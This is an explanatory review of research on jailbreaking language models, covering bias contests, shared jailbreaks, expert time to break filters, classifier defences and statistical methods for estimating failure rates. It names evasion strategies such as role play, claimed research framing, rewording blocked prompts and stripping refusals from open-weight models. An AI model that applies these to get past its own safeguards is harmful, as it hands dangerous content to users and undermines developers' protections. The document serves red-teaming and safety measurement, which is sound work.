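In late 2023, Pennsylvania State University held a contest in which staff and students tried to get biased output from any generative AI tool they liked. Most chose ChatGPT. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 people entered 75 valid prompts over 20 days. Each entry had to include a screenshot of the biased answer, so the contest collected only successes, and the total number of attempts is unknown.

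Many of the prompts were ordinary questions. One participant asked for ten love stories and found few gay couples in them. Another asked a model to choose between a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old for a data analysis job. Such results are closer to wrong answers than to jailbreaks. A few participants did use known jailbreaking strategies, such as role play or claiming a research purpose.

Guo and colleagues then checked whether the biases would appear again. They put 66 of the prompts into a standard format and ran each one 20 times on each of nine models. By their criteria, 53 of the 66 (80%) were reproducible, but the criteria were loose. A prompt that asked for free text passed if any model gave a biased answer even once. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a biased answer on each run would have about an 84% chance of passing in 180 runs. A prompt that asked for a choice between two options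 passed if any model chose the same option more than 70% of the time.

On the free-text prompts, between 17% and 29% of answers were biased, depending on the model. Someone who copied one of these prompts would usually have needed a few tries to get a biased answer, though some prompts may have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. The researchers also used different models from most of the contestants, so the rates reflect both how consistently the prompts worked and how well they carried over to other models.

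Penn State's announcement, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, made the stronger claim that everyday users' strategies were just as effective as experts' technical ones at producing biased answers. The main text of the 2024 version of the study contains no such comparison. The contest recorded only successes, so its results are evidence that plain questions sometimes produce biased answers, but not that they do so as often as technical attacks.

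The South Korean study of university prejudice by Kim and colleagues did record failures. Its participants, most of whom had no technical background, judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. They used widely available chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. The university approved the study in 2025, so the models were much newer than those at DEF CON.

The participants found the task hard, though. They rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7.0, and 14 of the 20 wanted more than the 45 minutes they had. Their distress also rose sharply, probably because they were asking the model to insult people like themselves. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants.

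The 52 successes also represent fewer than 52 separate weaknesses, because once participants had a prompt that worked, they tended to keep its structure and change the setting. One participant used role play in five of her eight attacks. Across the group, role play succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts, while presenting the request as a neutral description of society succeeded in 7 of 16.

People who were more sensitive to bias had more successes (a correlation of 0.49). Kim and colleagues see experience of prejudice as a form of expertise, and it may well have helped participants write better prompts. But participants also judged the replies, so a more sensitive person would have counted more successes even with the same prompts and replies. Independent judges could have separated these explanations, though they might have missed insults that the participants recognised.

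### How hobbyists work and learn

Unlike the participants in Yu's study, people who try this at home aren't cut off from others. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They looked for the most active people in online discussions, so most of the 28 worked in software or research, but they also included an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

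Apart from the professionals, most of the attackers estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. They worked largely by trial and error and relied on their sense of what a model would do. One said they had meant only to try out a question but got "trapped for an hour or two". Most did it out of curiosity or for fun. Most also kept no organised record of what they had tried, so they may not know how often they failed.

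People trying to jailbreak models learned mainly from each other, and for many of them skill depended partly on keeping up with what others had found. Someone would post an odd result on Twitter, Reddit or Discord, and others would adapt it and post their own versions. One interviewee refused to take credit for a widely read article on jailbreaks because most of its examples came from other people. Even a professional red-teamer started with an academic framework, then gave up on it and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

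Inie and colleagues note that developers constantly updated the models, so a jailbreak that worked one day might not work the next. Specific techniques became outdated sooner than the general strategies behind them. A hobbyist who understood why a jailbreak had worked could often build another, while someone who had only pasted it in had to wait for a new one.

### Copying a jailbreak

To copy a jailbreak, a person only has to find it and paste it in. The website JailbreakChat made this particularly easy from early 2023 to 2024. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how the site's users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and how the site listed the most popular ones first. A beginner could therefore start with the prompts that had worked for the most people.

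In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 had shared only one jailbreak, while 28 worked on an average of nine each over more than 100 days.

The five jailbreaks highlighted in the abstract worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure is only how long people could find the text online, and a jailbreak can stay on a website long after it has stopped working.

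The researchers tested the versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. Jailbreaks from the larger online communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, about 71% of them, including those that had been the most effective, worked less than 10% of the time.

The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The sum was harmless, so the jailbreak's wording seems to have triggered the refusal. Rewording the old jailbreaks made many of them work again, usually in fewer than ten tries, and three jailbreaks from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

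The distinction between copying and inventing jailbreaks is not very sharp, because a user can reword a copied jailbreak when it fails, as many of Yu's experts did with prompts they had seen before. Rewording takes less skill than inventing a strategy but more persistence than pasting a prompt unchanged. A study that shows its novices no examples will underestimate what a beginner with a search engine can do, at least until the developer blocks the jailbreaks that are easiest to find.

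### Mild requests and heavily guarded subjects

How much a jailbreak changes a model's behavior depends on what the model would have done without it. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 forbidden questions on 13 subjects, both directly and with shared jailbreaks. The percentages below are the shares of attempts it answered on eight of those subjects.

| Subject | Asked directly | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
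|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 98.7% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 99.3% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Health advice | 60.0% | 61.6% | 97.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |

Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on six models and call political lobbying the most vulnerable subject, because the jailbreaks succeeded most often there. But GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the lobbying questions when asked directly, and the average jailbreak slightly reduced the rate of answers. OpenAI's policy covered lobbying, but the model had evidently not learned to refuse it. Fraud is a much clearer sign of broken safeguards, because the average jailbreak raised the rate of answers from under 1% to 63%.

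For each of the 13 subjects, the best jailbreak worked at least 97% of the time. So in 2023, someone who copied a good prompt could get GPT-3.5 to answer questions about malware almost as reliably as questions about investments. Developers have since added separate filters for a few of the most dangerous subjects, so these figures can't be applied to the same subjects today.

The studies of people inventing their own jailbreaks mostly concern bias and misinformation, which are harder to guard against than requests for weapon recipes. A model can't refuse every request for a story with a prejudiced character or an account of what some people believe, because most people who ask have legitimate reasons. It has to judge each case, and a user can keep changing the context until it misjudges one. Fewer people have legitimate reasons to ask for a weapon recipe, so a developer may accept many mistaken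 refusals to block those requests.

Ordinary users can also tell when they have succeeded, though less reliably on dangerous technical subjects. Anyone can recognise a fake news story, and Kim's participants knew the prejudice they were looking for. But Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers could judge answers about making bombs or illegal drugs, which takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry. A novice might take a useless or wrong answer for a success if it sounds confident, so a user's claim of success on such a subject is much weaker evidence than a report that the model produced an insult.

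No published study appears to have measured how often untrained people succeed against the best-guarded systems of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides the closest evidence on skill. It found that jailbreaks assembled by experts worked better on every model than random combinations of the same components, but random combinations don't show how well novices would do.

The older success rates don't fill this gap. A 63% rate for getting insults out of a consumer chatbot doesn't imply a similar rate for a subject with its own filters, where even experienced jailbreakers have needed far longer than an afternoon to find a universal jailbreak. Novices may still succeed, because they can copy jailbreaks that experts have published. Whether a copied jailbreak works depends mostly on how quickly the developer finds and blocks it. A useful study would give untrained people an ordinary internet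 connection and a fixed amount of time, and have specialists judge the answers.

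## How long it takes experts to break safeguards

No study has tested untrained people on the best-guarded systems, so the most useful evidence is how long experts take to break them. This is a rough measure of difficulty because it varies with the expert's skill and luck. It also measures only how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not how hard it is to copy one that is already public.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

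The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two systems released six months apart. Experts searched each one for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer forbidden requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

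The two times are for different kinds of work. On the first system, the experts found and used a weakness that was already public, and a non-expert who came across the same information might have managed it too, if more slowly. On the second, they had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take "far longer" to develop a similar attack, but it hasn't published a measurement. Its expectation is plausible, because experts know many past attacks and where to look for weaknesses. But "far longer" could mean two days, or that most novices would never succeed.

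Even if most ordinary users would never find a jailbreak, a large group of them might. Suppose a novice needs 700 hours on average, 100 times as long as the experts, and that each hour of trying has the same small chance of success. If 10,000 people each tried for an hour, they would find about 14 jailbreaks. The real number would probably be lower, because many people would repeat the same failed ideas and developers can ban accounts that keep setting off their filters. But if even one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it.

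AISI doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made both, so the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours may not be one developer's progress over six months. Developers also differ almost as much at a single point in time.

### Subject, developer and access

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's testing team, gave rough times for two more comparisons.

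| Comparison | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, two kinds of request | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

Safeguards differ between subjects partly because some filters screen for only one kind of request, and partly because few legitimate users ask for help with a weapon. Coverage is uneven even within a subject, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

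Open-weight models are much harder to protect. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters that came with it, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people already have. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A non-expert may not need to break anything, because other people publish versions with the refusals already removed.

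### Why smarter models aren't necessarily safer

AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, although some people had expected models to become harder to jailbreak as they got better at understanding what a user was up to. AISI took attacks from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI and compared how often they worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

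Davies acknowledges that more capable models have a slight tendency to resist attacks better, but says this is far too small to explain a fortyfold increase in attack time. AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards. A low R² doesn't prove this, since other differences between the models could hide an effect of capability. The model that took 5 hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects is better evidence, because its general capability was the same in both tests.

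A model's greater capability can help an attacker. If the model can interpret a disguised request that a weaker filter can't, the filter lets the request through and the model answers it.

### What filters add

Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, are language models separate from the one they protect. The company writes a list of allowed and forbidden content, which allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. It then has Claude generate many examples of each kind and trains the classifiers on them. An attacker has to word a forbidden request so that the model understands and answers it, but the classifiers don't recognise either the request or the answer as forbidden.

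When Anthropic introduced *Constitutional Classifiers* in February 2025, it reported a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. People can adapt when an attack fails, so the company also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to every question on a list of eight or ten about chemical, biological or similar weapons.

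| Version tested | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, two-month bounty programme | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| First-generation design, further testing | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Final system, January 2026 | over 1,700 hours | 0 |

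The last three rows come from the follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026. The four jailbreaks of the first-generation design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against its replacement took 100 hours. These figures include only the hours reported by successful attackers, which is why a system can withstand thousands of hours of attempts by one group and still be broken by a single expert within a day or two. The comparison between 27 and 100 hours is also based on only five successes.

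Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is only weak evidence of progress. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a test of that length would find none about 63% of the time. The final system had the lowest rate of serious partial jailbreaks of all the versions in that paper, which is better evidence. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

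Breaking the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned straight away from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally update them and investigate suspicious accounts.

Filters also block some harmless requests. The prototype refused too many to be practical to release. The next version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, although in a sample of 5,000 this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The final system flagged 0.05%, and some of those flags may have been correct. The improvement also helps security, because a company is more likely to keep a strict filter running if few customers notice it.

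### Results from 2026

The best filters were soon broken. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested the technique on three Claude models with 25 forbidden biology requests. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the company's latest deployed classifier. Automation makes hours of expert time a less stable measure of how hard a safeguard is to break, because a tool that took specialists a long time to build may produce jailbreaks with little further work. Using such a tool still takes far more skill than typing requests into a chatbot.

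OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration error. Six hours is close to the earlier times for biology, which suggests that at least one developer now guards against cybersecurity misuse about as heavily as biological misuse.

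In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness by how much it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's software to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the forbidden requests in at least one of five subjects, a lower bar than Anthropic's. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts put together.

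| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were universal for the two strongest models. The $58 estimate for breaking Grok assumes that the attacker already has the software, so a beginner couldn't do it for that price alone. But some of the components came from public forums and code collections, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

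The technical report behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* also supports AISI's point about uneven effort. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had broken a version of it in six hours. OpenAI's changes may have helped, but the tests also differ. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks and left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, while AISI's experts could keep adapting their attacks until one worked. A model that passes FAR.AI's test is therefore safe from many of the attacks a beginner might copy, but not necessarily from a determined specialist. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

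### Easy jailbreaks and strong safeguards

Davies points out that social media makes jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look very hard. Both can be accurate, because a company may work much harder to prevent some kinds of misuse than others. It may report strong protection against biological misuse on the day it releases a model, and within hours someone may post a screenshot of abusive content that they got from the same model in ten minutes.

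A screenshot also usually contains one answer, whereas the long expert times are for jailbreaks that work across a whole set of requests. In Anthropic's demo, 339 people got past the first question and only four got past all eight. Each of the 339 could have posted a genuine screenshot of a jailbroken Claude, although the system went five days before anyone completed the challenge. (The number of participants Anthropic reports is also 339, so it apparently left out everyone who failed the first question.)

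Some company results are for the model alone, and others are for the model with its filters. In tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept trying got the model itself to produce forbidden biological content, but OpenAI reports that a filter identified the most serious cases. It also reports that the released system blocked every serious jailbreak the company had verified from those tests. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but weaker evidence that the system would block jailbreaks nobody had tried yet.

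### What a jailbroken model provides

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give a useful answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The published example seemed to show the beginning of instructions for a bomb, but the complete answers they examined were mostly vague or incoherent.

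They designed a score that takes quality into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. If a model agrees to help but gives only generalities, its answer might be rated 0.1 for specific and 0.3 for convincing, for a score of 0.2. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a complete success. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, such a program's scores were on average 0.48 higher than people's, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 higher.

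With this score, only two of 37 jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But someone who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best answer would have averaged 0.95. A person with internet access could have written a good answer to any of the requests within an hour, so a high score means that the safeguards failed, but not that the user learned anything hard to find.

The model may have answered poorly because it was still partly refusing, or because the jailbreak had made it worse at the task. To tell which, Souly and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to a model that never refuses and to harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer quality the most, probably because a complicated prompt gives the model more to deal with besides the question.

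Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. In one version, they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's own safeguards would react. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

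tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a model normally gets 90% of answers right but only 45% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The figure excludes refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. Some jailbreaks barely affected accuracy, but the worst reduced it by 92% in maths. A user who tried that one would have got a reply nearly every time, but almost always a wrong one.

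These losses have shrunk as models have improved. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. With AISI's automated technique, Opus lost only 2%. Even when jailbroken, Opus did better on all five sets than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. However, their questions were multiple-choice. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%.

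Developers can also train a model to answer a dangerous request with something harmless. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that OpenAI's models may respond to a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. A grader that checks only for a cooperative opening would count this as a jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several graders on two datasets and found that StrongREJECT's method, which checks for refusal and quality separately, still performed well.

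A non-expert who copies an old, elaborate jailbreak may get a much worse answer than the model could give, and would probably not notice if the subject is technical. The jailbreaks that experts spend hours developing are more serious. AISI reports that they extract information nearly as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards provides.

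## From a failure found to a rate of failure

AISI can report how long its experts took to break a system because they kept track of their time. Most people hear about a model's failures without any count of hours or attempts. Without that count, they can't conclude that a model fails often because someone found a failure, or that it is reliable because no one did.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

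Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of producing a failure, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that one attempt produces no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts in a row produce none is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a user who makes 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure. But a million such users can expect about 2,000 failures in total. Nearly all of the users would call the model reliable, while someone who read a web page collecting the 2,000 failures might think it was useless.

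If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, 64% of users who make 20 attempts will find at least one failure, and the other 36% will find none.

A short run without failures doesn't show that failures are rare. A model that fails about 14% of the time would still complete 20 attempts without a failure 5% of the time, since (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 when p is about 0.14. So 20 clean attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives roughly the same limit. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 clean attempts, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

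Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 once each, without any jailbreak, and it refused them all. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to their strictest automated judge. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. If the failure rate were the same for every request, a rate of only 0.7% per answer would be enough to produce the judge's figure.

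### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that attempts don't affect each other, but people who probe models learn as they go. Say a user's first ten attempts each have a 1% chance of working. The tenth gets a partial answer, and the user builds on it, which raises the chance to 20% for each of the next ten. The user then has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. With the chance fixed at 1%, the formula would give 18%.

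Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. If a model always gets a certain question wrong, asking it 20 times reveals no more than asking once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured how much this matters. The researchers wrote 136 easy questions, some about images, and made three near copies of each by changing details such as names or the order of clauses. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 questions six times. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would answer a question and its three copies correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

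The middle column below shows what that figure would be if every answer were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy.

| Model | Right on one try | 16 in a row, if independent | 16 in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

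The measured figures are much higher because each model's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single tries wrong and would typically get all four tries wrong on 2.1% of the questions, so its mistakes were nearly always repeated. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, was much less consistent. On about 31% of questions, four tries would give both right and wrong answers, so a user who posted one of its mistakes might well find that nobody else could reproduce it.

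The mistakes carried over much less to near copies of a question. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of the groups right 16 times in a row, only slightly more than the 77.4% expected if its results on the four versions of a question had been unrelated. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake in a group, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four versions. A user who wants to know how often a model fails at a certain kind of question will therefore learn more from asking twenty different questions than from asking one question twenty times.

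The estimate of 2,000 failures among a million users doesn't require the failures to be independent, because expected numbers add up either way. But if all the failures come from one question, the total could be far higher in a week when that question goes viral and close to zero the next.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of a failure proves that p isn't zero, but very little else. The million users with 20 attempts each would together have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure even if the model failed only once in about seven million attempts. Someone would almost certainly have a failure to post whether the true rate was one in ten or one in a million, so readers can't tell which it is from the post alone.

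Counting posts about failures doesn't show how often a model fails, because popular models get more attempts. If each user makes 20 attempts, a model with a million users that fails once in 10,000 attempts will produce about 2,000 failures, while a model with a thousand users that fails once in 100 will produce about 200. If users post the same share of failures for both, the more reliable model will have ten times as many failures posted online.

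The missing information is mainly the attempts that didn't work. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event could calculate a success rate of 15% only because they had logged every conversation, including the ones nobody submitted. People at home seldom keep such a log and may never repeat a question. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 people worked on logic problems from a law school admission test, half of the people using AI. Most of those using ChatGPT rarely prompted it more than once per question. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether a wrong answer is typical.

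Screenshots often omit the settings too, and these can matter as much as the choice of model. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance of getting a group right 16 times in a row was 67.6% at its highest reasoning level and 35.3% at a low one. Without the model version, readers also can't tell whether the failure still exists.

Selection affects formal tests as well. Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong at least once. The models' error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did in a single try. If anything, that figure overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had dropped questions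 that fewer than three of four people could answer. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Only 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise, so altered riddles, though popular online, caused few of the mistakes in this test.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, and users then send it billions. If the test finds no failures, that puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is still high enough to allow thousands of failures a day.

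In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by measuring how close it comes to producing a failure. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model refuses one request 999 times in 1,000 and another every time. If each is tried once, the model will usually refuse both, but their elicitation probabilities are 0.1% and zero.

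When n requests have different elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one failure becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A larger set of requests will usually contain some that are more effective than any in the test, so the task is to predict how effective the best ones will be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

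log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds. The researchers find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

This means that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If this continues, one request in 10,000 will reach 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 2%. So a developer that had seen no request with more than a 0.1% chance of eliciting the failure could expect to meet one with a 2% chance among 100,000 requests.

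Jones and colleagues tried this on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it could lead a developer to release a model it should have fixed.

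As a shortcut, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they missed answers that gave the same information in different words. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ. It could work well for failures that ordinary users run into by accident, if the developer tests on a representative sample of real use. It is much less suited to jailbreaks, because someone who revises a prompt that almost worked is sending requests that weren't in any earlier sample. The largest sets in the study were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, and a forecast for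 billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further.

### How instructions change the success rate

A success rate also depends on what an organisation tells its testers to do. Feffer and colleagues measured the size of this effect by giving an AI attacker 45 versions of a red-teaming brief. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. They tried the attacks on five open-weight models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 results were usable.

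| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The researchers deliberately varied only the feature in the last row. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so other differences between the originals could explain part of those effects.

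For comparison, Feffer and colleagues estimated that switching models typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and switching the kind of harm by about 1.24. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same model simply because one asked about physical harm and the other about psychological harm.

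The level of detail in the instructions mattered more for some models than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm only in general terms, compared with 5.3% when they named a specific severe harm, probably because its developer had trained it to refuse the most obviously dangerous requests. A red team that tried only those requests would have thought the model considerably safer than it was. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that testers weren't instructed to look for.

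### Why published success rates often can't be compared

Even on the same model, which of two attacks works more often can depend on the rules of the test. Nguyen and colleagues used Vicuna, an older open model, to compare an attack based on fiction with one that repeatedly rewords the request. The fiction attack worked on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the rewording attack on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, the fiction attack worked on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not be the only reason for the change.

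A fair comparison collects the same number of answers for each attack and for the plain request. Otherwise a study may credit an attack with successes that repeating the plain request would also have produced, as happened with Llama 2.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes. If it grades 50 answers to each request, it will report at least one success on 39.5% of requests even if every answer was harmless. This is the same formula as before, with the judge's error rate in place of p.

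The judge's mistakes can also favour one kind of attack. In the case where Nguyen and colleagues' judges disagreed most, the more generous judge looked only for refusal phrases. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing it or helping with it.

A reader who wants to compare rates from two papers needs to check that both papers used the same requests, number of tries, judge and model settings. If these differ, the gap between the rates may not be due to the attacks or the models.

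### How people generalise from an answer

People rarely know how often a model fails, so they guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People usually didn't change their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to prompt a change.

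They then trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimates. The average predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference can be rational, since anyone who expects a model to be right should learn more from a mistake than from a success. But people are also more likely to see failures, because those are what others post, so the two effects push opinion in the same direction.

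Successes can mislead people too. In one of the study's examples, people who saw Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's predicted expectations matched eight models' actual answers. GPT-4 came first when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. When mistakes were treated as so serious that a person would need to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, though only narrowly (0.379, against 0.392 for the best). This is probably because GPT-4 gave more right answers, which led people to trust it on questions it couldn't answer.

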